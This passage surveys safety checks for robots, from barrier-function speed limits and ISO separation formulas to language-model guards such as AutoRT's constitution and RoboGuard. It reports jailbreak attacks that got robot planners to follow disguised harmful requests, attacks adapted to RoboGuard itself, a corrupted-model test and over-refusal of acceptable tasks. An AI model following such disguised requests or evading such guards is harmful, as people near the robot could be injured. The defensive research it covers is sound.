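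In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested the design on a wheeled rover. A neural network drove the rover along a corridor, while an isolated, trusted part of the same computer measured distances with a laser scanner. The trusted part capped the rover's speed at 1.5 m/s near an obstacle and at 1 m/s closer in. If the rover got closer still, the trusted part stopped it until a person confirmed that it could continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, it was stopped within 100 milliseconds.

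The researchers also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The caps slowed the rover where the walls were close, and it still finished the course. Because the caps are isolated from the main controller, someone who takes over that controller can't change the limits. But the researchers had to find those limits by experiment, partly because the rover's wheels slipped on the corridor floor, so another floor would need new ones.

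### How a barrier function limits speed

Simplex switches from one controller to another, whereas a control barrier function can make small corrections. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the robot's situation by a state x, which might include its position and speed. A designer chooses a function h so that the safe states are those where

h(x) ≥ 0

The filter then looks for the command u that is closest to the desired command u_des while h falls no faster than a set rate:

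minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

The constant α sets how quickly the robot may approach the edge of the safe region. The general theory allows other increasing functions of h in place of αh. Some earlier methods required that h never fall, which would stop a robot from moving towards someone even on the far side of a room.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a person who is standing still. If d is the distance between them in metres, then h = d − 0.5. When the robot approaches at speed v, d shrinks by v metres every second, so dh/dt = −v. With α = 1 per second, the condition becomes

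v ≤ d − 0.5

The robot may approach at up to 1.0 m/s from 1.5 m away, but only 0.2 m/s from 0.7 m away. If the main controller commands 0.8 m/s, the filter allows it at 1.5 m and reduces it to 0.2 m/s at 0.7 m. The speed limit shrinks in proportion to the distance left to the 0.5 m line, so the robot never quite reaches it.

This is a mathematical guarantee, but it depends on three assumptions.

First, the robot must measure d correctly. If its camera measures 0.9 m when the true distance is 0.7 m, the filter allows 0.4 m/s, twice the safe speed. If the camera misses the person, the filter sets no speed limit.

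The second is that the robot can change speed as the filter requires. A robot following the cap must slow down at a rate of αv, which is a gentle 1 m/s² in this example. With α = 5, it could keep moving at 1.0 m/s until it was 0.2 m from the line, but would then have to brake at 5 m/s². An arm that can brake at only 2 m/s² would need 0.25 m to stop, so it would cross the line. Ames and colleagues point out that the same condition drives a robot back if noise or modelling errors push it out of the safe region. This correction is useful, but the robot may have hit someone before it takes effect.

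The third assumption is that the person stands still. If the person walks towards the robot at speed w, the condition becomes v ≤ d − 0.5 − w. At a distance of 1.5 m and a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, v can be at most −0.6 m/s, so the robot has to back away at 0.6 m/s or faster. It may be unable to do so because there is a wall behind it or its motors are too slow. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, note that when safety and motor limits conflict, there may be no command that satisfies both. They derive ways to test for such conflicts in advance, but only for systems with fairly simple dynamics.

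### From a standard to a speed limit

Factories already use a speed limit of this kind, called speed-and-separation monitoring. The robot slows down as a person approaches and stops before they can touch. A technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, set out the method in 2016. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, absorbed most of that specification. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formula for the separation distance is now a binding part of the standard, although whether a company must follow the standard depends on the law.

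The protective separation distance S_p is the smallest gap allowed between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give parameters for an industrial arm that allow a worked example. The arm takes 0.15 seconds to react and brakes at 2.5 m/s². Suppose it is moving towards a person at 1.0 m/s, so that braking takes 0.4 seconds:

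| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.4) = 0.88 m |
| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.15 = 0.15 m |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | 1.0² ÷ (2 × 2.5) = 0.20 m |
| C | How far a hand or other body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensors detect it | |
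| Z_d | Uncertainty about the person's position | |
| Z_r | Uncertainty about the robot's position | C, Z_d and Z_r together: 0.25 m |
| **S_p** | | **1.48 m** |

The single margin of 0.25 m replaces the last three terms. The walking speed of 1.6 m/s is the default for a system that doesn't measure how fast people move (*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics*, 2021). It is a brisk walk, so someone running would exceed it.

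Solving the formula for the robot's speed turns the standard into a controller, because each distance then has its own cap. With these parameters, the caps are close to those of the simple barrier function:

| Distance | Cap from h = d − 0.5, α = 1 | Cap from the separation formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.56 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.02 m/s |
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.41 m/s |

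The barrier function guarantees that the robot stays half a metre away from someone who stands still. The separation formula allows for someone who keeps walking, but it guarantees only that the robot has stopped before they meet, so the person can still bump into a stationary arm.

The formula can also stop a robot very often. Parma and colleagues ran a simulated arm for just over four hours alongside recorded human movements. With the standard formula as a speed cap, the arm completed 41 laps of its task. They then tried a barrier function that used the person's measured acceleration to predict the smallest gap between person and arm during an emergency stop. An arm that could swerve freely completed 994 laps, but reached only 63% of its target points and swung into the operator's workspace. One that could slow down and make only small detours completed 789 laps and reached 93%.

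In Parma and colleagues' test on a real arm, h sometimes became negative when the operator approached quickly, while the arm was still moving towards them, because the motors couldn't reverse it in time. This limits their conclusion that the framework "mathematically guarantees safety". The researchers suggest a larger safety margin, which would reduce the number of extra laps.

### When contact is allowed

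When a robot has to work within reach of a person, power and force limiting can be used instead of keeping a distance. It allows contact but limits how hard the contact can be. The standard distinguishes transient contact, where the person can recoil from a blow, from quasi-static contact, where the robot traps part of the body. An annex gives limits on force and pressure for 29 regions of the body. Hartmann and colleagues note that the annex is only informative, but the standard requires companies to measure the forces and pressures in their own installations.

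For a blow, a force limit can also become a speed limit. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes the method, which caps the energy that the robot can transfer to the body. Let F be the largest permitted force, k the stiffness of the body region, and m_r and m_h the effective masses of the robot and of that region. Treating the body as a spring gives

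v_max = F ÷ √(μk), where μ = 1 ÷ (1/m_r + 1/m_h)

In an invented example, F is 100 newtons, k is 25,000 newtons per metre, and the masses are 10 kg and 40 kg, so μ is 8 kg and v_max is about 0.22 m/s. This cap applies at any distance, whereas the robot in the earlier example may go faster whenever the person is more than about 0.7 m away. Hartmann and colleagues therefore expect separation monitoring to remain the better choice for fast work. The speed cap also doesn't protect a trapped hand, since a slow arm can keep pressing until something limits its force.

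The 2025 edition drops the term "collaborative robot" because safety depends on the whole application, including the task and what the robot is holding. For example, an arm that is harmless holding a sponge may be dangerous holding a knife. The standard excludes medical robots, service robots that deal with the public and consumer products for the home, so it wouldn't cover the tea-carrying robot.

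### Filters that take meaning into account

An ordinary collision filter treats the air above a laptop as free space, even if the robot is carrying a full cup of water. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a filter that takes account of what the objects are:

1. Cameras produce a three-dimensional map of the scene, and software labels each object in it.
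2. A language model answers questions about the object in the robot's hand and each object in the scene. For a cup of water and a laptop, it answers that the cup must not go above the laptop, that the robot should take care nearby, and that it should not rotate the cup.
3. The system turns "above the laptop" into a region of space, and defines h so that it is negative inside the region.
4. The barrier function then filters each command as usual. To make the robot more careful, the system lowers the rate at which it may approach the region.

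The team tested the filter on a real arm that a person controlled remotely. In the scene with a laptop and books, an arm carrying water was violating at least one constraint 59.4% of the time without a filter, and 41.9% of the time with a filter that only prevented collisions. With the full filter, the arm violated no constraints in any of the 40 test runs. The full filter still allowed the arm to carry a dry sponge over the laptop.

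The zero means that the arm obeyed the constraints the system had written, but not that those constraints were right. On a test set of more than 50 constraints, the language model found 99% of those it should have, but only 60% of those it proposed were correct. Extra constraints are safer than missing ones, though they make the robot avoid places where it could safely go. The researchers also adjusted their questions until the model did well on this set, so it might do worse on new scenes. They built the maps beforehand and assumed that nothing moved except what the robot was carrying, so if someone moved the laptop, the forbidden region would stay where it was.

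Some accidents are hard to describe as a region of space. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a safety filter to stop a robot from spilling sweets when it picked up an open bag. They trained a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of the robot's actions, on 1,300 recordings, and labelled the images that showed a spill. The filter learned to recognise situations in which a spill was already unavoidable, such as just after the robot had jerked up the closed end of the bag, and it takes over before the robot reaches one of them.

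The team tested the filter with a controller they had deliberately trained to hold the bag badly. Over 15 runs, the filter cut the number with a spill from 11 to 4, a 63.6% reduction, and most of the remaining spills were small. The filter reduces a hazard that nobody knows how to write as an equation, but it lacks the main advantage of Simplex, because its monitor and backup controller are both learned and neither is verified.

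Later work has found weaknesses in learned filters. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports that a world model can make over-optimistic predictions in unfamiliar situations, so the filter misses the danger. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that if the model compresses a safe and an unsafe situation into the same internal description, the filter must treat them alike.

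Other researchers let people state the limits in words. The system in *From Words to Safety* (2025) fits spoken or written instructions into prepared templates, then finds the objects mentioned and enforces the limits as the robot moves around. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* trains one filter to accept many different constraints stated in words. The filter reduced violations in tasks such as wiping a table and stacking blocks, but it generalized only partly to constraints outside its training.

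### Harm without movement, and harm from stopping

Like the consequence engine's motion simulation, these filters miss harms that don't show up in movement. A robot that lifts a man out of bed makes the same movements whether or not he has agreed to it, and it can deceive a patient through speech alone. A forbidden region can keep a robot out of a bathroom, but its camera may still see in from the hall. Safety filters can be combined with ethical rules, so that a SLEEC rule requires the man's assent before the lift and a filter then limits the speed of the lift. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with fewer on ethical and social questions.

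When a filter finds no safe way to continue, the usual response is to stop. That generally works well for a factory arm, but stopping isn't always safe for other machines. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup is a set manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

In an experiment from *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a robot had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax overheated, so doing nothing was unsafe. A filter that used only an ordinary camera failed to prevent overheating in 85% of trials, because the camera couldn't detect heat. A filter that also used an infrared camera succeeded in all 20 trials.

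The same problem could arise halfway through lifting the man out of bed. If a nurse hurries over to help, a robot that follows the separation formula will slow down and then stop, leaving him suspended. The Simplex design doesn't require the backup controller to stop the robot, so engineers could instead verify one that lowers him gently back onto the mattress.

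## Checking robots driven by language and vision models

Vanderelst and Winfield's Ethical Layer chose among at most five destinations, and Arkin's governor checked only proposed strikes. A robot that plans with a large language model has no such short list of options. If its owner says "get the living room ready for the baby", the model works out the steps, which could include moving a lamp, picking coins off the rug or shutting the cat in the bathroom. Nobody can write a rule for every possible plan in advance.

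Several teams have therefore used learned models for the check as well. Such a model can recognise that coins are a choking hazard without a rule about coins. But a main argument for a separate checking layer was that engineers could verify a small set of rules, and they can't verify a language model in the same way.

### A constitution for office robots

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, faced this problem in AutoRT, a system for collecting training data. Over seven months, 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts at tasks in four office buildings, and the system itself proposed the tasks. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, describe the process:

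1. A vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, describes the scene in front of the robot and names five objects in it.
2. A language model reads the description and proposes tasks.
3. A language model reviews each task. It either rejects the task with a reason or assigns it to an autonomous program or to a person operating the robot remotely.
4. The system picks one of the accepted tasks at random.

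In steps 2 and 3, the model's instructions include a *robot constitution*, a list of rules in ordinary English. Some rules adapt Asimov's laws. Others exclude tasks that involve people, animals, sharp or fragile objects, or electrical equipment. Others cover the robot's physical limits, since it has only one arm and can't lift heavy things.

In a sample of 259 proposed tasks, the model's review step accepted 14 of the 31 that the researchers judged unsafe or infeasible. It also rejected 28 acceptable tasks, which does little harm in data collection but would annoy someone who had asked for one of them. All 14 bad tasks it accepted had gone to remote operators, who refused to carry them out.

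The researchers also set up five scenes with things the robot should leave alone, including lifelike toy animals, sharp objects and people. They then removed the constitution from one step or both:

| Constitution used in | Accepted tasks that were safe and feasible |
|---|---|
| Neither step | 5 of 34 (15%) |
| Review only | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Proposal only | 26 of 39 (67%) |
| Both steps | 25 of 30 (83%) |

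The written rules helped, but a sixth of the tasks that passed both steps were still unsuitable. Ahn and colleagues conclude that a language model may not follow its instructions, so people still have to supervise. In the trial, one person watched three to five mobile robots. The reviewing model also received only a description of the room, so it could not reject a task for being near a child if the first model had left the child out of the description.

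### Rules generated from imagined accidents

AutoRT's developers wrote its constitution by hand, which limited it to dangers they had thought of. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues had models write the rules instead. They started with an ordinary photograph of a home or office. A vision-language model suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The vision-language model then invented situations, good and bad instructions for the robot, and a rule against the bad ones. After a chainsaw was added to one image, the model wrote the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

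The same process produced questions for the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether a model can tell that an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. Other questions came from US hospital records of injuries, such as those from falls and burns. The researchers also photographed scenes for questions that can't be answered from the words alone. For example, "place finger under this" is harmless or dangerous depending on what "this" is. People voted on the right answers to many of the questions.

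To improve a rule, a language model generates a case in which following it would be wrong, then amends the rule to cover that case. Asimov's first law, read strictly, would stop a robot surgeon from cutting into a patient, so the amended version requires the robot to minimise harm. This repeats until the model finds no more such cases or reaches a set number of rounds.

Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. They ran each test twice. In the second run, they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still to obey its constitution, as a stand-in for a model that someone had corrupted. These are some of the scores:

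| Constitution | Normal | Values reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two lines about a good person, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The 84.3% that the researchers highlight is the average in the last row. In normal use, the best generated constitution scored only about four points higher than no constitution, and a much shorter one scored slightly higher still. Part of the four-point gain may come from how the question was worded. Without a constitution, the researchers asked whether an instruction was undesirable, which they admit is more ambiguous than asking whether it breaks a rule.

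Detailed rules helped far more when the model's own values were reversed, because a model can apply "do not leave the fenced area" without knowing what is good. This is useful evidence, but the test corrupted the model only mildly, and a model that an attacker had really taken over might ignore the constitution too.

The winning constitution is also about 298,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit constitutions before using them, which is hard to do properly at that length. A version with 32 rules and about 12,500 characters averaged 82.3% and would be a more sensible choice. Amendments do not always help. Ten rounds of them lowered the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

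In a live demonstration, the model correctly objected to using a knife on a hand. It also objected to cutting a banana, because it applied a rule about being careful with fragile items that a person would know was not meant for fruit.

Sermanet and colleagues propose putting the constitution in a separate "safety brain", a checking layer between the planning model and the robot's body. They did not build the full system, but they tested a second model on seven driving situations in which an attack had made the first model issue a harmful command. The second model judged all seven correctly with some constitutions, and also with no constitution when instructed to reason step by step and treat the scene as real. Seven cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that having a second model check commands may matter more than the text of the rules.

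### From judging danger to stopping for it

A model that can identify a bad instruction may still not notice danger developing in front of it. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues test for this in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, using ASIMOV-2.0, the next version of the benchmark. They test whether models understand that a box may be too heavy to lift, or that nobody should hand a hot coffee to a child. In some questions, the model is given limits for a particular robot, such as 10 kg per arm, and must point to the objects the robot may lift. In others, it watches a video of an accident and must identify the last moment at which someone could have prevented the injury. These video questions test a checking layer much better than a question about a sentence does, because a robot can't use a correct answer that comes a second too late.

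In July 2026, Google DeepMind added ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests a model in charge of a robot, alongside the Gemini Robotics 2 family. In that family, a reasoning model called ER 2 plans the task and calls a vision-language-action model to carry out the movements. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the benchmark measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is unsure.

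Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model outperformed its predecessor, ER 1.6, and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The model also stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and had it resume work only once the area was clear.

In this design, the model that plans the task must also recognize when the plan is dangerous, so a mistake about what is in the room could affect both the plan and the check. Google DeepMind doesn't rely on the model alone. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover. Its 2025 *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* recommends pairing the action model with a reasoning model for semantic safety and with low-level controllers that prevent collisions and limit force.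 These controllers serve the same purpose as the motion filters described earlier.

Google DeepMind warned in an earlier version of its safety page that stopping for people was "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so a factory could not use it in place of certified equipment for keeping people and robots apart. In the model card for ER 2, Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, for more on known limitations. Someone deciding whether to put a robot in a nursery would need to know about limitations specific to robots, such as how often the robot fails to see a crawling child.

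### Grounding the rules, then checking the plan

Language models usually refuse openly harmful requests. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) found that a robot planner based on GPT-4o complied with only 1.3% of such requests, but with 92.3% when they used an automated attack to disguise them.

The RoboGuard checking layer also uses a language model, but this model never receives the user's request, so a cleverly worded request can't manipulate it directly. It receives a few general rules, a description of the robot's abilities and the robot's current map, which lists places, objects and the routes between them.

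RoboGuard's first stage turns the general rules into specific ones for the robot's surroundings. Suppose the map shows a man in the bathroom. The model reasons through the rule "respect people's privacy" and writes a constraint such as "never go to the bathroom". It writes the constraints in linear temporal logic, a formal language that can express conditions such as "always", "never" and "eventually". RoboGuard then joins them into one specification:

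φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a plan has to satisfy every constraint.

The second stage, which uses no language model, translates the proposed plan into the same logic and runs it step by step through an automaton, a simple machine whose states record whether the robot has kept to the constraints. The plan "go to the hall, go to the bathroom, look for towels" fails at the second step.

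Ravichandran and colleagues describe this stage as following the original plan as far as safety allows, but their published algorithm returns the whole plan if it passes and otherwise replaces it with the safety specification. The replacement keeps the robot out of the bathroom but does not send it to look for towels elsewhere.

The second stage provably always returns something that satisfies φ_safe, whatever the planner proposes, but the proof doesn't cover the first stage. If the language model fails to write a constraint about the bathroom, the second stage will approve a plan to go there because the plan still satisfies φ_safe.

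To test the system, the researchers wrote 70 harmful requests covering seven kinds of behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit or colliding with a person. They tried each request on simulated maps of a small indoor area, a large one and an outdoor one. These are the shares of harmful requests that succeeded:

| Type of request | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.3% | 0.2% |
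| Disguised by an automated attack | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Attack adapted to RoboGuard's responses | | 2.5% |
| Attack with full view of RoboGuard's workings | | 5.2% |

The reported fall from 92% to below 2.5% therefore applies to attackers who prepared without access to RoboGuard. An attacker who knows its inner workings succeeds about twice as often, which is still far below 92%. On a real wheeled robot, the attack succeeded on all 35 requests without RoboGuard and on none with it.

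The remaining failures came from the first stage. In some tests, the model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool. When the researchers removed step-by-step reasoning from this stage, the success rate of attacks in the office maps rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

RoboGuard also let the planner complete all ten of the harmless tasks in the test. But those tasks involved finding objects and inspecting safe areas, so they provide little evidence about cases where privacy conflicts with helping someone who has fallen.

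The researchers acknowledge that RoboGuard, like any layer that depends on the robot's perception, needs an accurate map.

### Watching the robot after it starts

A plan can be safe when the robot starts and dangerous a minute later. RoboGuard handles some of these changes by rewriting its constraints when the robot's map changes. In one trial, the robot set out to find and hit a person who was not yet on its map. RoboGuard allowed the search, then blocked the approach once the robot had found the person. But RoboGuard checks plans, so it would not detect that an arm was gripping someone's wrist too hard.

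Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, propose a layer that stays in charge throughout the action. The planner can only request skills from a registered list, and each skill comes with a record of its risks, the permissions it needs and whether the robot can undo it. Suppose the planner asks to pick up a cup in a room with people in it:

1. An admission check confirms that the robot has this skill and may use it here.
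2. A policy check can allow the request, change it, refuse it or refer it to a person. Here it lowers the grip force and the speed.
3. While the arm moves, a watcher compares its force, speed, position and progress with the rules.
4. If someone steps too close, the layer pauses the arm and asks a person what to do.
5. If the grip slips, a recovery component can try again, return the arm to a safe position or hand over control.

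SLEEC@run.time runs a similar loop, but Qin and colleagues add explicit procedures for undoing a failed action and for human takeover. They compared their layer with simplified versions of AutoRT's filter and RoboGuard in 1,000 simulated trials:

| Measure | AutoRT-style filter | RoboGuard-style check | Runtime governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions stopped before they began | 96.2% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
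| Violations detected during the action | 0% | 0% | 61.3% |
| Unsafe actions that continued | 100% | 100% | 22.2% |
| Successful recoveries | 32.0% | 38.3% | 90.7% |

The zeros were guaranteed because the researchers gave the two rival systems no way to monitor an action. Their "RoboGuard-style" check also differs a lot from RoboGuard. It repeats a rule check with tighter limits on force and speed, whereas RoboGuard has a language model write new constraints from a map. The comparison is fair evidence that checking only at the start misses later problems, but it doesn't show how RoboGuard itself would have performed.

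The 61.3% figure is even weaker evidence about real robots, because no sensor had to detect anything. The researchers assigned a fixed probability of detecting a violation to each of four settings, from a relaxed simulation to a room shared with people. These probabilities were 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which average 0.6, so the result is close to the number they put in. When they raised the probability to 1 in all four settings, detection reached 96.4%. They warn that greater sensitivity would cause more false alarms, but give no false-alarm rate for this test.

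The layer did worst at detecting people who came too close, catching only 24.8% of cases. Qin and colleagues explain that it checks for people only in the setting designed for shared spaces, which they consider a calibration issue. It looks more like a design mistake. Someone who wanders into a supposedly empty area is in particular danger, because nothing else in the robot's behaviour allows for them.

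The registered list of skills restores some of the order lost to open-ended planning. It suits a language model that calls separate skills such as "grasp" and "navigate", but Qin and colleagues admit that it doesn't suit a model that turns camera images directly into movement, because such a model makes no skill calls for the layer to refuse. For robots that use such models, they suggest limiting speeds and workspaces instead.

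### A risk score that reads only words

A much simpler learned check gives each task a score and blocks it if the score is too high. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions. For a new task description, the model gives a probability p that the action is unsafe and 1 − p that it is safe. The governor then calculates a risk score:

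R = 0.6p + 0.2(1 − m) + 0.2V

Here m is the larger of the two probabilities and V is their variance. If R is below a set threshold, the robot arm carries out the task. Otherwise it moves to a safe position.

The second term is supposed to make the governor more careful when the model is unsure, and it does so. The third term has the opposite effect. When the model is unsure, the two probabilities are nearly equal and their variance is close to zero. When it is confident, they are far apart and the variance is high. Using the sample variance, which fits the range of scores that the researchers report, the formula gives:

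| p | 0.6p | 0.2(1 − m) | 0.2V | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.096 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.594 | 0.002 | 0.096 | 0.69 |

When the model is almost certain that a task is safe, most of the risk score therefore comes from the model's confidence. This does little damage in practice, because R still rises whenever p rises. For the same reason, a threshold on R gives the same decisions as a suitable threshold on p, so the two extra terms add nothing.

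The classifier's errors are a bigger problem. The researchers held back a fifth of their data for testing. The model correctly recognised 1,173 acceptable actions and 866 ethically sensitive ones. It wrongly flagged 324 acceptable actions and missed 419 sensitive ones. Its accuracy was therefore

(1,173 + 866) ÷ 2,782 = 73.3%

There were 1,285 sensitive cases, so it missed 32.6% of them. It also memorised its training data, and its error on the held-back data roughly tripled as its training error fell towards zero. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut acknowledge the overfitting, but call it consistent with a "conservative supervisory safety filter". A conservative filter would stop too many actions and let few bad ones through. The share of sensitive cases this filter missed was larger than the share of acceptable cases it wrongly flagged.

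A classifier of this kind might catch a request that sounds harmful, but even a perfect one could not protect the child on the rug, because its input is a description of the task and includes no sensor data. "Carry the tea to Grandfather" gets the same score whether the room is empty or the child is reaching for the cup. The researchers present the governor as an addition to ordinary physical safety controls and plan to add vision and proximity sensing.

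### Moral reasons and repeated small violations

A planner that weighs the user's wishes and the moral rules together may disregard a rule that conflicts with those wishes. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) proposes separating the two. A Moral Module applies explicit rules to what the robot observes and determines which kinds of action are permissible. A Decision-Making Module, which contains the AI agent, then chooses the specific action that best serves the goal. A Guard blocks the action if it is not of a permitted kind, and can ask for another or suggest one.

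For the tea-carrying robot, the Moral Module might permit only deliveries that stay out of the child's reach, leaving the other module to choose the route and speed. A Moral Advisor, such as a human supervisor or a committee of experts, reviews particular cases and gives reasons for any correction. People can then change a moral rule without retraining the planner. The Guard's task is difficult, though, because it must recognise whether a particular arm movement counts as staying out of reach.

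All of these checks look mainly at one action or plan at a time. But a care robot that glances into a bedroom once by mistake is very different from one that does it thirty times a day. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, therefore score a robot's behaviour over time. Their layer changes the main controller's command u₀ to the command u that minimises

‖u − u₀‖² + ηΨ(u)

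where Ψ measures how badly the command breaks the rules, and η sets how much this matters. The formula resembles a safety filter's, except that it treats a violation as a cost rather than ruling it out. Suppose a robot wants to move at 1.0 m/s where the limit is 0.2 m/s, and Ψ is the excess speed in metres per second. With η = 1, the formula slows the robot only to 0.5 m/s. To bring it down to the limit, η would have to be at least 1.6.

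The layer also adds up violations into a total that Batzorig and colleagues call "mechanical guilt", much like the guilt score in Arkin's design:

G = D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + …

Here D₀, D₁ and so on are the violations at each step, and γ is a number no greater than 1. If γ is below 1, later violations count for less. With γ = 0.99 and one step per second, a violation after five minutes counts about 5% as much as one at the start. This discounting makes sense for planning ahead, but it is a strange way to monitor a working robot, whose latest behaviour should matter most. Setting γ to 1 would make all violations count equally, whenever they occur.

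In a simulation with four agents crossing a shared space, near-collisions occurred in 18.7% of time steps without the layer. Applying rules to each agent separately reduced this only to 17.9%, but adding a rule about the distance between agents cut it to 3.1%. A further rule against deadlock lowered it to 2.4%, while the share of completed tasks fell from 96.4% to 91.5%. Most of the improvement came from the distance rule, which a barrier function could also enforce. Batzorig and colleagues have not yet tested the layer on physical robots or compared it with other methods for keeping several robots safe.

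## Proving that a checking layer follows its rules

De Sanctis and colleagues ran 750 random test cases on their software for a rehabilitation robot. It passed them all, but an untested case could still have failed. For systems small enough to examine completely, model checking removes this doubt by covering every possible run.

### Every run of a small program

Suppose a checking layer for the tea-carrying robot keeps track of two facts: whether a child is near and whether the robot is moving. It lets the robot start only if no child is near. A child may arrive or leave at any moment. The engineers want the layer to have this property:

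□(near → ◇stopped)

The symbol □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". Whenever a child is near, the robot must therefore stop at some point.

The robot is either moving or still, and a child is either near or not, which gives four possible situations. The model checker begins with the robot still and no child near, then follows every change that could happen next. In one run, the robot starts, a child arrives and the robot keeps moving, because the layer checks for children only at the start. The model checker reports this run as a counterexample. A tester who always put the child on the rug before the robot started would have missed this fault. The engineers then add a rule that stops a moving robot if a child is near. The model checker now examines every possible run and finds none that breaks the property, which proves that the property holds.

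Each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of situations, so 20 facts allow about a million. A whole robot also has camera images, joint angles and motor speeds, which take far too many values to list. A separate layer is much easier to check because it can work with a few facts such as "child near". *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends leaving a robot's high-level decisions to symbolic software, which works with explicit facts and rules, so that engineers can verify them. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) note in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* that symbolic software is often easier to verify, but that learned software typically copes better with large problems.

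### Programs with beliefs and intentions

Several of the verified layers are BDI agents, programs organised around beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the program's information about the world, desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. These terms name stored data and don't imply that the program has a mind. The programmer writes a library of plans. As *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes, the robot adopts a plan when an event matches the plan's trigger and the robot's current beliefs satisfy the plan's condition.

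Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, wrote a very small agent of this kind for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear stores. It has a single plan, which amounts to this:

```
WHEN the belief "too close" appears
   send the stop command
   add the belief "stopped"
```

An engineer can see from this agent's beliefs exactly why it stopped the robot, and a model checker can test the same beliefs. Benjumea and colleagues used AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), which runs an agent program, then returns to each point where the program received information and tries every other possible input. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) notes that AJPF checks the code the agent will actually run. It does this beforehand, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

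Writing B(p) for "the agent believes p", they proved:

□(B(too close) → ◇B(stopped))

They also used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool, to check the component that passes speed commands to the motors. They proved that a model of this component sends a speed of zero while a stop request is active and otherwise passes commands on unchanged. When they moved obstacles into the robot's way in the laboratory, it stopped every time.

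The proof is weaker than the safety requirement that the robot stop immediately if an obstacle is within 5 cm. AJPF can't express exact times, so the proved property allows any delay. In addition, the belief "stopped" comes from the agent's own plan and not from a sensor on the wheels, so the agent would form this belief even if the cable to the motors had come loose.

### A hole, two humans and 25 squares

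Dennis and colleagues used AJPF in 2015 to check the consequence engine that Winfield's team had tested on e-pucks. They could not check the original directly, because it was written in Python and AJPF works on Java. They rewrote it as a declarative program, which states what makes an action acceptable instead of calculating a weighted sum.

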